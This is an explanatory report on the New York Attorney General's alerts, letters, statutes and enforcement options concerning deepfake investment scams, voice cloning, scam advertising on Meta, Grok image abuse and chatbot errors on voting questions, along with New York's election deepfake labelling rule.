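# The New York Attorney General's warnings and legal action on deepfakes, voice cloning and AI election misinformation

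## The office, its forms of action and its fraud powers

The Attorney General of New York is the state's elected chief legal officer. Under section 63 of the Executive Law, reproduced in Justia's *General Duties* (2025), the Attorney General brings and defends every lawsuit in which the state has an interest and runs the legal business of its departments. The Office of the New York State Attorney General (OAG) is also the state's chief civil law enforcement office. It investigates fraud and other illegality in business and can take those responsible to court. Its criminal powers are narrower. County district attorneys prosecute most crime in New York, and the Attorney General steps in mainly when the governor or a state agency asks or a statute gives the office a role. This helps explain why OAG's record on AI consists of warnings, letters and civil cases.

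Letitia James has been Attorney General since 2019. Since 2024 her office has warned investors about fake celebrity endorsements, published guides for voters, tested chatbots on voting questions, written to technology companies and acted against election robocalls. Most of this work concerns deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, and it can be used in a fake video or on its own in a phone call. The New York Attorney General (2024) gave an example when announcing the office's 2024 election guide: fake audio in a real person's voice, instructing people to take certain actions.

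### From alert to settlement

OAG's mildest option is to publish a consumer alert (or, for securities, an investor alert), such as its 2024 warning about deepfake investment scams. An alert is public advice that binds nobody and accuses no named wrongdoer of breaking the law, so OAG needs no particular level of proof to issue one. A run of complaints or a pattern in the news is enough. However, nobody gets to contest an alert, and no judge reviews the facts behind it.

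A guide also has no legal force, but it gives more detailed instruction. It can also help the office collect evidence. With the 2024 election guide, James asked voters to file complaints about false voting information and attach a copy of the content.

Letters to companies go further because they name someone, though the recipient can still ignore them. Some are coalition letters, in which many states sign a single text, such as the one 35 attorneys general sent to xAI in January 2026. xAI owns the social network X and makes Grok, the chatbot built into it. Users had been prompting Grok to "undress" photographs of real women and children. James signed for New York. The headline of *New York AG Letitia James-Led Bipartisan Coalition Presses xAI Over Grok Safeguards* says she led the group, but in the statement below it she speaks of joining, and Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI,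 Issue Letter of Concern* lists the leaders as Connecticut, North Carolina, Utah and Pennsylvania.

The signatories wanted xAI to explain how it would stop Grok from producing nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, remove existing material, suspend the users responsible and report them to the authorities. They also wanted X users to be able to block Grok from editing their pictures, and they wanted an assurance that the new safeguards did more than put the feature behind a paywall.

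As far as the states' announcements show, the attorneys general relied on evidence from outside their own offices. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI over Reports* (2026) pointed to media reports. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI over Grok’s Creation of Nonconsensual* (2026) cited an analysis that counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one 24-hour period. The coalition also used xAI's own marketing, which, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, promoted Grok's permissiveness as a selling point. Such evidence justifies pressing xAI for answers, and the attorneys general worded their legal claim with matching caution. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* raises the concern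 that Grok's outputs "may violate" state and federal civil and criminal laws.

It is hard to say how much the letter itself achieved, because xAI had met some of the attorneys general in the preceding days and had already introduced limits that, by the coalition's account, seemed to have reduced the volume of images. The signatories still had no assurance that the limits would last, and a letter cannot compel a company to give one.

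OAG can issue subpoenas, which order people to testify or hand over documents, under each of the fraud laws described below. None of these laws sets a level of proof that OAG must reach first. Section 63(8) of the Executive Law also lets OAG, with the governor's approval, inquire into "matters concerning the public peace, public safety and public justice". This power is not confined to business, so in principle it could reach a political deepfake that nobody made for money. In these inquiries, and in those under the Martin Act, the state's securities fraud statute, it is a misdemeanor to ignore a subpoena without reasonable cause. It is also a misdemeanor for officials or witnesses to disclose a witness's name or testimony without permission, so the absence of a public investigation into an AI scam is weak evidence that OAG never opened one.

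Under the state's consumer and securities laws, the Attorney General may sue once she believes, "from evidence satisfactory to" her, that someone has broken the law or is about to. She decides whether the evidence is enough to file, but to win she has to persuade a court, and only the court can order the defendant to stop or to pay.

A settlement is the most forceful form of action for the party concerned, and often the quickest. Subdivision 15 of section 63 lets the Attorney General accept an "assurance of discontinuance" instead of suing. The business promises to stop the practice and may agree to cover the costs of the investigation. If it breaks the promise, evidence of the breach is prima facie proof of the original violation, meaning that it suffices unless the business rebuts it. A consent decree is stronger still, since a court enters the agreement as an enforceable order. Neither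 requires a trial, so the terms a party accepts may differ from what a court would have found.

### Executive Law 63(12)

Subdivision 12 of the same section gives OAG its broadest fraud power. The Attorney General has to show repeated fraudulent or illegal acts, or persistent fraud or illegality, in the conduct of business. The statute defines both "repeated" and "fraud" broadly. "Repeated" covers a separate act done again and also conduct that affects more than one person, so one fake video that drew in several investors could qualify. "Fraud" includes any deception, misrepresentation, concealment or false promise, as well as unconscionable contract terms, and a victim's reliance or loss is not part of the definition.

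The word "illegal" in 63(12) matters as much as "fraudulent" because it allows OAG to build a case on violations of another law. In a ruling available on FindLaw, a New York appeals court described the statute this way, saying the Attorney General may "also" seek relief under it when a business has repeatedly broken the consumer laws.

The Attorney General applies to the supreme court, which in New York is the ordinary trial court, on five days' notice. The judge may forbid the conduct, order restitution and damages and, in an appropriate case, cancel the certificate under which the business operates. The subdivision doesn't provide for a fine, so OAG has to rely on another law for a penalty. The subdivision's main limit is that it applies to "business", which makes it difficult to use against a partisan who posts a fake clip of a candidate but has nothing to sell.

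### General Business Law 349 and 350

Section 349 is New York's main statute against deceptive business practices. Until February 2026 it prohibited only deception, in any business, trade or service in the state. Section 350 bans false advertising (New York State Senate, 2014). The next section, *False advertising* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines this as advertising of a commodity or a job that is "misleading in a material respect". The definition covers omissions of material facts, and it covers sound as well as words and design, so a voice clone of a celebrity praising a product clearly falls within it. It also covers sellers who falsely imply that a government body endorses them, which might include some fake endorsements by officials. An election deepfake advertises neither goods nor jobs, so section 350 is of little use against one.

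The remedies under section 349 are an injunction and restitution. Section 350-d adds the penalty that 63(12) lacks. Anyone who breaks either the deception or the advertising rule owes the state up to $5,000 for each violation, according to the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023). The section does not define a single violation, so the total for an advertisement that thousands of people saw depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The contents list in the New York State Senate's *Protection From Unfair, Deceptive, or Abusive Acts and Practices* (2026) shows a separate section with an additional penalty for consumer frauds against elderly people.

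OAG works under several constraints here, all of them in the text of section 349 in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025):

- Before suing, it must notify the target by certified mail and allow five business days for a written reply, unless it is seeking urgent relief and finds that notice would not be in the public interest.
- A defendant who complies with the applicable federal rules, as federal agencies or courts interpret them, has a complete defence.
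- Broadcasters and print publishers are exempt for the advertisements they carry. The exemption does not mention websites or social networks.

The FAIR Business Practices Act widened section 349. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 (HSF Kramer, 2026), and it took effect on 17 February 2026, according to the statute and *Businesses Beware* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026). The legislature's stated reason was that a law against deception alone had "proven insufficient" (New York State Senate, *Purpose and intent of article*, 2025).

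Section 349 now also prohibits unfair and abusive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand the terms of a product or service. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of someone's ignorance of the risks, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the other party to act for them.

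The Act also widened the law's reach in two ways. State courts had limited the Attorney General to "consumer-oriented" conduct, or conduct with an impact on the public at large, as Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains. The Act removed that limit, so OAG can now act for businesses and charities that have been cheated. It also states expressly that OAG may sue people outside New York who do business in the state. Private plaintiffs can still sue over deception, for their actual damages or $50, whichever is greater, but only the Attorney General can bring a claim of unfairness or abuse.

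These changes matter little for a scammer with a deepfake, since faking an endorsement was already deceptive under the old wording. They matter more for intermediaries, such as a firm that sells voice cloning without checking whose voice a customer uploads. Such a firm may deceive nobody, but OAG could now argue that its practice is unfair. OAG would have to prove that the injury outweighs the product's benefits, which would be strongly contested. Everything OAG did about AI fakes in 2024 and 2025 came under the older, narrower text.

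### The Martin Act

The Martin Act, article 23-A of the General Business Law, covers fraud in securities and commodities. It defines fraudulent practices broadly. According to the New York State Senate's *Investigation by attorney-general*, they include any deception, misrepresentation, concealment or false promise in the sale, promotion or advertisement of a security, or in investment advice about one, within or from New York. The Attorney General may investigate "either upon complaint or otherwise" and may require sworn written statements. A fake video in which a well-known investor recommends a stock is therefore the kind of conduct the Act covers, and OAG could investigate it before any victim complained.

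The Act's procedures favour the investigator. Under FindLaw's *Examination of witnesses and preliminary injunction* (2026), OAG can ask a judge before any trial to order witnesses to testify, and the judge may attach a preliminary injunction to that order. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 353* makes a defendant's refusal to answer a material question prima facie proof of fraud, and the court may issue a permanent injunction on that basis alone. The court can also order restitution and bar the defendant from selling securities to the public in New York. Unlike the consumer statute, the Act has criminal provisions, including a misdemeanor and a felony listed in the contents of the New York State Senate's *Fraudulent Practices In Respect to Stocks, Bonds and Other Securities*.

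All this applies only when a security or commodity is involved. A scam that uses a grandchild's cloned voice to beg for bail money involves neither, so OAG would have to rely on section 63(12) or section 349 instead.

### Who does the work

The Bureau of Internet and Technology, part of the Economic Justice Division, and the Civil Rights Bureau, part of the Social Justice Division, have shared the work on election fakes. Lawyers from both bureaus worked together on the 2024 guide, as the New York Attorney General noted when releasing it. Sharing the work makes sense because a fake message about polling places involves both technology and voting rights.

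On 17 November 2026 James announced a dedicated team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET), headed by Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel for the Economic Justice Division. According to the FingerLakes1.com staff report *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), the unit sits in that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, and OAG was still hiring for it. Its remit includes digital scams, privacy, cybersecurity and online safety. It will also lend technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in the office, which may be its most useful role in deepfake cases.

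Its largest new duty, enforcing the RAISE Act, has little to do with fakes. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that ASSET will lead enforcement of the act, which from 1 January 2027 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Penalties start at $1 million for a first violation and reach $3 million for later ones, according to Orrick. A law against unsafe chatbot features for children takes effect in June 2027.

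ASSET can use several existing laws that apply more directly to fakes: the ban on deceptive business practices, the law against distributing harmful intimate images (including AI-made ones) and the Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act, which requires advertisers to disclose when they use AI in place of human performers. Neither press report lists the state's labelling rule for political deepfakes among the laws the unit can use.

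Federal attempts to override state AI laws have not so far affected OAG's general fraud powers. As of 29 November 2026, the main attempts were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill then before Congress, would bar some new state obligations on AI developers but keep generally applicable law, a description that fits 63(12), sections 349 and 350 and the Martin Act.

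## Scam alerts and the complaints behind them

Since 2024, OAG has issued three alerts about investment scams that can involve AI. The first, on 29 August 2024, was entirely about deepfakes. The other two, in February and April 2026, covered older kinds of fraud in which a deepfake can help scammers attract victims or hide who they are.

### The deepfake alert of August 2024

OAG issued the alert after New Yorkers complained about fake videos of celebrities and business leaders promoting investments (New York Attorney General, 2024). It named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Warren Buffett as examples of people scammers imitate. The office did not say how many people had complained or how much they had lost.

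The scammers start with real footage, often an interview, and use AI to change the voice and mouth movements so that the person seems to endorse their scheme. They run the video as an advertisement on social media or broadcast it as a fake livestream on a platform such as YouTube. Because the tools are easy to get, scammers can make many versions with different faces for different audiences.

The rest of the scam needs no AI. The scammers move the conversation to an encrypted app such as WhatsApp or Signal, take a first payment and show the victim a fake website where the investment appears to grow. Some victims put in hundreds of thousands of dollars. When they try to withdraw, the scammers refuse or demand fees and "taxes", and eventually disappear. Supposed recovery services may then approach the same victims and take more money.

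Finger Lakes Daily News' *NY AG Warns of AI Investment Scams* carried OAG's advice in full. Most of it was about the offer rather than the video. OAG told people to distrust guaranteed returns, pressure to invest at once, investment requests from famous people and demands for cryptocurrency sent to a private wallet. It also advised them to look up the seller on BrokerCheck, a public register of investment professionals, and to search for the original footage. If someone they knew suggested an investment, they were to check with that person by another route, such as a phone call.

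### Pig butchering and the Meta alert

The second alert came out on 17 February 2026, according to Orrick's *New York attorney general warns of increasingly prevalent ‘pig butchering’ scams* (2026). "Pig butchering" is the scammers' name for fattening up a victim with friendship or romance before taking the money. *AG James warns of “pig butchering” investment scams* (2026) describes a courtship that can last for months before the scammer mentions an investment, usually in cryptocurrency or foreign currency. OAG told people to be suspicious of anyone who wants the relationship kept secret or interferes when a bank questions a transaction.

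AI is only a small part of this alert. A list of tips in Newsday, credited to both OAG and the local Better Business Bureau, includes a warning that scammers can use AI to alter video calls and hide their identity. This warning matters because a video call is an obvious way to check whether an online friend is real.

The third alert, on 6 April 2026, concerned Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all owned by Meta. The full text in Yonkers Times' *Attorney General James Warns New Yorkers of Investment Scams on Meta Platforms* sets out two schemes. One is the "pump and dump":

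1. An advertisement on Facebook or Instagram shows a well-known figure, such as the fund manager Cathie Wood or Kevin O'Leary of the television show *Shark Tank*, and offers "insider" membership or guaranteed tips. Some advertisements use lesser-known advisers whom a particular community trusts.
2. The scammers press anyone who clicks to move to WhatsApp or Telegram, out of sight of the platform's moderators.
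3. In a group chat, supposed experts recommend a low-priced stock or a cryptocurrency, and false testimonials back them up. The first tips sometimes make money.
4. The victims invest large amounts, which drives up the price. The scammers sell at the top, the price collapses and the victims are left with the loss.

The other is a confidence scam, in which the trading itself is fake:

1. An advertisement promotes an investment platform or strategy. It may lead to a page that looks like a news article and asks for contact details. One example in the alert promised profit with a "ChatGPT bot".
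2. A friendly "adviser" gets in touch, sometimes daily, and guides the victim to a professional-looking site or app, often a copy of a real one.
3. A small first investment appears to grow within days, and the scammers may let the victim withdraw some of the profit. Reassured, the victim invests far more, sometimes with money borrowed from family or friends.
4. When the victim asks for the money, the scammers demand a commission or tax, then find further excuses. They vanish once the payments stop.

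In both schemes, a deepfake is useful mainly at the first step and is optional even there. The alert's sample advertisement for the first scheme simply used a photograph of O'Leary without his permission.

Unlike in 2024, OAG did not tie this alert to complaints from New Yorkers. Other states published similar warnings the same day, including California's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Californians of Investment Scams* (2026) and Pennsylvania's *Attorney General Sunday Warns Pennsylvanians to Beware of Investment Scams* (2026). Pennsylvania described its warning as part of a coalition's effort to make Meta review advertisements more thoroughly, and parts of its text match New York's almost word for word. The April alert is therefore weak evidence of a new trend specific to New York.

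### Cloned family voices

In the 2024 alert, voice cloning is one part of the fake video. OAG does not appear to have issued a separate alert about scammers who phone people using a cloned voice of a family member. Its closest warning is about the "grandparent scam", in which a caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble and begs for money. Yonkers Insider's *Attorney General James Issues Warning About Scam Targeting Grandparents During Pandemic* (2021) dates the warning to 6 January 2021.

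That warning was about human impostors, who needed excuses for sounding wrong that a scammer with a good voice clone doesn't need. Newsday reported at the time that, according to OAG, a grandparent might not notice the voice was wrong because the caller was crying, the background was noisy or the line was supposedly bad.

Several other attorneys general have also warned about cloned voices, though on thin evidence. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Urges Illinois Residents to Be Alert for Phone Scammers* said that scammers can clone a voice from snippets of audio on social media, but acknowledged that the office had received no direct reports of AI scams aimed at Illinois residents. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Warns of the Danger of Artificial Intelligence Voice-Clone Scams* said only that scammers "appear to be using" voice clones. The D.C.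 Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Issues Consumer Alert to Protect District Residents* reported an upward trend but gave no figures. OAG's 2024 alert was better founded than these because people had at least complained.

The advice in these alerts is largely familiar. Illinois and Arizona both suggest agreeing on a family code word and calling the relative back on a trusted number. Talk of the Sound's *On Grandparents Day, A.G. Underwood Issues Warning About Scam Targeting Grandparents* (2018) shows that OAG was already recommending a code word under James's predecessor. New Yorkers who follow the old advice are also protected against a voice clone, but someone who feels sure of a voice may see no reason to ask for the code word unless a warning has mentioned AI.

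### What the complaints and loss figures can show

Complaints are good evidence that a scheme exists and reaches New Yorkers, but a poor guide to how common it is. Many victims are too embarrassed to report a scam, as OAG noted about the grandparent version, and publicity can bring in more complaints without any change in the number of scams. OAG's yearly tally doesn't help much either, because a deepfake investment scam could fall under more than one of the leading categories. For 2025, these included retail sales, internet services, cars, credit and banking, and disputes with landlords, according to *New York Attorney General Releases Top 10 Consumer Complaints of 2025* (Cox, 2026).

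The FBI's report for 2025 was its first to detail losses from AI-related scams, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses nationwide, according to FOX 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Across all internet crime, the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints and recorded nearly $21 billion in losses, according to HCC's *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*. AI-related cases therefore made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

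The average AI-related complaint involved roughly $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. The type of scam may explain part of the difference. Investment fraud accounted for almost half of all scam losses, so if scammers use AI mostly for investment fraud, losses in AI-related complaints would be above average even if AI added nothing to them. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing similar scams run with and without it, which the complaints do not allow.

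The FBI figure also covers much more than celebrity videos, including fake social media profiles, voice clones and identity documents. It is still below the "billions of dollars" a year that the 2024 alert expected deepfake videos to fuel. The true total is probably higher, because victims have to report the crime and realise that AI was involved, which is less likely when the fake is convincing. However, this likely undercount doesn't confirm OAG's forecast.

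Two other totals are larger because they measure different losses, and neither separates out AI. Americans reported over $12.5 billion in fraud losses of all kinds to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, according to Newsday. Newsday also cited a University of Texas study that put worldwide losses from pig butchering scams at nearly $75 billion between 2020 and 2024.

### Looking for mismatched lips

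In its April 2026 alert, OAG suggests that a video may be a deepfake if it seems slightly "off" or if the sound doesn't quite match the lips. Its 2024 alert did not include this tip. There, OAG warned that a deepfake can be difficult to recognise from the video alone, and described scammers altering mouth movements to make the new words look natural. OAG therefore added a visual test while deepfakes were becoming more convincing. By October 2026 it was telling voters that fabricated content had become harder to recognise, according to *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026).

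A visible mismatch between a speaker's lips and words is a good reason to stop, but a perfect match is only weak evidence that a video is real, and a viewer who finds nothing wrong may trust it more. The check also doesn't work for still photographs or phone calls. Looking up the seller's registration is safer because it doesn't depend on the quality of the fake. OAG warns that scammers also impersonate registered advisers, so a resident who finds a real name on BrokerCheck should still contact that adviser through the firm's published number.

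### The letter to Meta and the cases that followed

Ten months before the Meta alert, James and other attorneys general wrote to the company about the problem. The letter had 42 signatories, according to *42 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Meta to Take Action* (2025), from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). NAAG's *Investment Scams on Facebook/WhatsApp* (2025), the letter dated 5 June 2025, describes the pump-and-dump scheme, which used advertisements showing Cathie Wood, Joe Kernen of CNBC and the investment strategist Tom Lee.

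Its evidence was more specific than that of the alerts. A New Yorker had reported losing over $100,000 after joining a WhatsApp group that falsely claimed ties to a well-known investment firm. Two people in Pennsylvania had lost $89,000 and $40,000. The most telling evidence against Meta was that New York's investigators were still receiving scam advertisements months after reporting such advertisements to the company. The attorneys general concluded that scammers could get past Meta's mostly automated checks just by changing their advertisements.

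The attorneys general asked Meta to improve its process, for example by vetting advertisers more carefully and having people review advertisements before they run. They wrote that Meta should stop running investment advertisements altogether if it could not make the process more effective. They called pump-and-dump schemes securities fraud but did not accuse Meta of breaking any law. The text of the letter does not mention AI or deepfakes, but the advertiser checks they wanted would catch a scam that used a synthetic video as well as one that used a stolen photograph.

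The August 2024 and April 2026 alerts cite no statute, and OAG has not publicly linked an enforcement case to any of the three alerts. The closest match is a joint investigation with Brooklyn's district attorney and the state's financial regulator. According to the Brooklyn District Attorney's *Joint Investigation Disrupts Cryptocurrency Scam that Used Facebook Advertisements and Scam Websites* (2025), the agencies seized over 100 web domains, recovered $140,000 and froze another $300,000. The scammers targeted Russian speakers, and many of the Facebook ads that victims described featured a deepfake of Musk.

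The Brooklyn District Attorney's office said it had regularly received complaints about the scheme since October 2023, before OAG's first alert. The investigation also showed that the scammers used stolen cryptocurrency to buy more Facebook advertisements, according to FX News Group's *NY watchdog disrupts crypto scam, Meta shuts down 700 accounts*, and Meta closed the accounts after learning of the investigation.

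OAG had not sued Meta over scam advertisements by late October 2026. Rhode Island did so on 22 October, and its Attorney General's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* described the state as the first to bring such a case.

### Who could answer for a $20,000 loss

Suppose a resident of Queens sees a Facebook ad in which a deepfake of Musk recommends a trading app. She moves $20,000 from her bank to a cryptocurrency exchange, then sends it to the scammers and can't get it back.

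The legal case against the scammer is straightforward. Section 349 covers the fake advertisement. Executive Law 63(12) also applies if other people fell for it, and the Martin Act applies if the app claimed to sell securities or commodities. A court could order the scammer to repay the $20,000 and pay the state a penalty.

All of this depends on finding the scammer, or at least the money. Investigators can sometimes find the money. In a separate case over a text-message job scam, OAG's Investor Protection Bureau and the Queens district attorney froze more than $2 million in stolen cryptocurrency after a referral from federal agents, according to the U.S. Secret Service's *Attorney General James Stops Text Message Scam* (2025). The Queens resident's best chance is therefore to report the loss before the scammers move her money out of reach.

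A case against **the payment firm** would be harder. The bank and the exchange didn't deceive anyone merely by carrying out her instructions. OAG could argue that a firm acts unfairly if it keeps sending customers' money to accounts it has good reason to suspect. But if the bank warned her and she went ahead, OAG would struggle to show that she could not have avoided the loss. Even without a warning, a firm that had followed the federal rules would have a defence.

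As a platform, Meta has a special defence in Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating online platforms as the publisher of what their users post. Meta would rely on it if the scammers made the video themselves and only uploaded it. In March 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed under Section 230 the original complaint of two Florida financial advisers, who had sued Meta after fraudsters used their likenesses to promote a stock, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*. The advisers later dropped their claims about the advertisements and relied instead on the impersonation in WhatsApp chats, which Meta argues Section 230 covers even more clearly.

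The answer may change if Meta helped to make the advertisement. In a related case, *Bouck*, the same judge refused to apply Section 230 because Meta's own AI tools had generated the offending images and text. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that the investors still lost because the judge found that federal securities law barred their state claims. That was a private class action, so the same obstacle would not necessarily stop a suit by OAG, and neither ruling binds a court in New York. For the Queens resident, the outcome could depend heavily on whether the scammers used Meta's tools to produce or polish the fake Musk.

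Rhode Island's complaint seems designed with this in mind. It alleges that Meta helped create and refine scam advertisements and aimed them at the people most likely to respond. It also alleges that Meta misled the public about its efforts to stop them, and a company's statements about itself are not content posted by someone else. Meta calls the suit "unfounded" and points to more than 159 million scam advertisements it has removed (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

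OAG could make both arguments under section 349, and it could now add that running such advertisements is unfair. That claim would be the most vulnerable to a Section 230 defense if it relied only on Meta's decision to run the scammers' ads.

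## Election guides, the letter to ten companies and the chatbot test

OAG's election work in 2024 dealt with people using AI to deceive voters and with chatbots giving voters wrong answers without anyone intending it.

### The August letter

In August 2024 James wrote to ten social media and AI companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. According to ABC News' *New York Attorney General Letitia James warns tech giants* (2024), she argued that generative AI had made deceptive content much easier to produce. She asked for an in-person meeting and written answers about the companies' policies. A month earlier, a video of Kamala Harris with a cloned voice had spread widely on X. Its creator had called it a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying so.

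ABC News noted that James did not tell the companies they had to reply, but added that any request from an attorney general implies possible enforcement. The California Attorney General (2024) was blunter a few weeks later, reminding eight companies that state laws against deceiving and intimidating voters might apply to posts on their platforms and to AI-generated content.

Neither OAG nor the companies appear to have published any answers, so it is impossible to tell whether the letter changed anything.

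Most of the ten companies had already signed the Munich accord, a voluntary pact on AI and elections. Twenty companies signed it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, not in February 2023 as ABC News reported. They set out ways to detect and label deceptive AI content but did not promise to remove it. James sent her questions six months after the accord, when the companies could be expected to have something to report.

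### The first voter guide

On 5 September 2024, the OAG published its guide for voters. New York had already seen some political fakes. City & State's *State AG warns of AI-driven election misinformation* (2024) listed an audio clip in which Manhattan's Democratic Party chair seemed to insult an Assembly member, and a deepfake of another Assembly member, Alex Bores, in a prison jumpsuit.

OAG told voters to look for unnatural appearances and movements, odd lighting or sound, and stories that no established news outlet had reported, according to NY State of Politics (2024). It told them to be especially careful with emotional or surprising content and to check anything suspicious with an official source before sharing it. The guide also advised against relying on chatbots, and Newsday (2024) noted that this advice covered the AI overviews in Google's search results.

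### The chatbot test

OAG then tested several chatbots with sample voting questions. They "frequently provided inaccurate information", according to the alert of 1 November 2024, carried in Long Island Life & Politics' *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information*.

The alert described two errors, one of which was that some chatbots gave the wrong voter registration deadline. This could have convinced people they were too late to register when they still had time. New York had moved the deadline in 2023 from 25 days before an election to ten, so the chatbots may have been repeating the old rule.

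The other error was about early voting in Kings County (Brooklyn). A chatbot answered that voters could use "any designated early voting site within the county". That is generally true elsewhere in the state, but New York City assigns voters to specific early voting sites based on where they live. A Brooklyn resident who believed the chatbot could have gone to the wrong site.

OAG did not name the chatbots or say how many questions it asked or how many answers were wrong. The test therefore shows that these errors happened but not how common they were, and no company could check the result for its own product. Newsday reported that the office had also received calls from voters, but the alert did not identify anyone who had lost a vote.

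The alert also came after registration had closed on 26 October, so its warning about deadlines could no longer help anyone that year. Its warning about Brooklyn could still help voters because early voting ran until 3 November.

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, also said voters should consult official channels because Claude was not trained often enough to have current information about specific elections, according to NBC Miami's *AI chatbots aren't reliable for voting information, government officials warn* (2024).

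### How often chatbots get voting questions wrong

A larger test from January 2024 provides some figures that OAG's alert left out. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts, who put 26 questions to five models and rated the 130 answers. A majority of raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with about one in five answers inaccurate, while Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral each gave inaccurate answers more than 60% of the time.

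One of their questions produced much the same mistake as in OAG's test. When asked how to register to vote in Nevada, four of the five models gave a registration deadline weeks before the election, although the state allows registration on Election Day.

Angwin and colleagues did not claim their sample was representative. They tested the models through software developers' interfaces, and Meta called the analysis "meaningless" for that reason, saying its consumer chatbot mostly directed people to official sources when given the same questions.

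Chatbots have improved since these results, but estimates of how much vary widely, largely because researchers count different things as errors. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026), which checked factual claims against official sources, is at the favourable end. In autumn 2025, it found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of those from Google's AI search. In early 2026 it found none, though that round covered fewer states. Many answers were still incomplete, and ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers.

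Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The study covered news in general, so its election questions probably went well beyond how to vote.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports the test most similar to OAG's. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. Of the answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 12% were wrong or outdated, and most of the rest left out something a voter might need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a full and accurate answer 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark.

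In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%. The usual problem was a missing exception or deadline rather than a false statement, but such omissions can also keep a person's vote from being counted.

The study did not cover New York. The researchers chose some states because their rules had recently changed, which probably makes the models look worse than they would across the whole country. They asked each model each question only once per language, so small differences between models mean little.

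Old rules caused many of the mistakes. Five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a problem with a ballot signature. The models handled a rule better when the question was specifically about it. In 10 of 12 answers to direct questions about an identification field on Utah's mail ballots, they mentioned the fallback for voters who leave it blank. They mentioned it in only 4 of 36 answers to more general questions about voting by mail. A Brooklyn voter who asks a chatbot about early voting has the same problem, because she wouldn't think to ask about assigned sites unless she already knew that the city assigns them.

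The most recent figures, from October 2026, come from a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, and ChatGPT to one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

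OAG's advice to check with an election board therefore still makes sense, even though the evidence behind its test was thin. About half of American adults used chatbots by June 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to survey figures cited by the States United Democracy Center. With more people using them, chatbots could mislead more voters even at a lower error rate.

### The guide of October 2026

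OAG updated its guide on 14 October 2026, and the biggest change was to its advice on spotting fakes. The office warned that more sophisticated fakes might lack the visual and audio clues from 2024 and that AI detection tools are not always accurate, according to *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing*. It instead advised voters to confirm any unexpected voting instructions with the state or county board of elections, whether they arrived by text, phone, postcard or lawn sign.

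Unlike the lip-sync tip in April's investor alert, this check works however good the fake is. However, an election board can confirm only facts such as a polling place or a deadline, not whether a candidate really made the remarks in a video. For that kind of fake, voters depend more on news outlets and the state's labelling rule.

### The labelling rule

Since 2024, section 14-106 of New York's Election Law has required a label on political communications that contain "materially deceptive media". The definition published by the New York State Legislature covers images, video, audio and text that a reasonable person could not tell from reality. The material must show something that did not happen, or significantly alter something that did. It can be made with AI or other software.

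Under the statute, as published on FindLaw, any person, campaign or organisation that distributes or publishes the communication with "actual knowledge" that the media is deceptive must label it. A video must carry the words "This video has been manipulated" in text at least as large as any other text in it. Broadcasters must announce the manipulation at the beginning and end of an ad, according to the law firm Lerman Senter.

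LegiScan's *NY S09678* shows that lawmakers tightened the knowledge requirement from "knows or should know" to "actual knowledge". The change protects people who share a fake in good faith, but makes the rule harder to enforce against a campaign that deliberately avoided asking where a clip came from.

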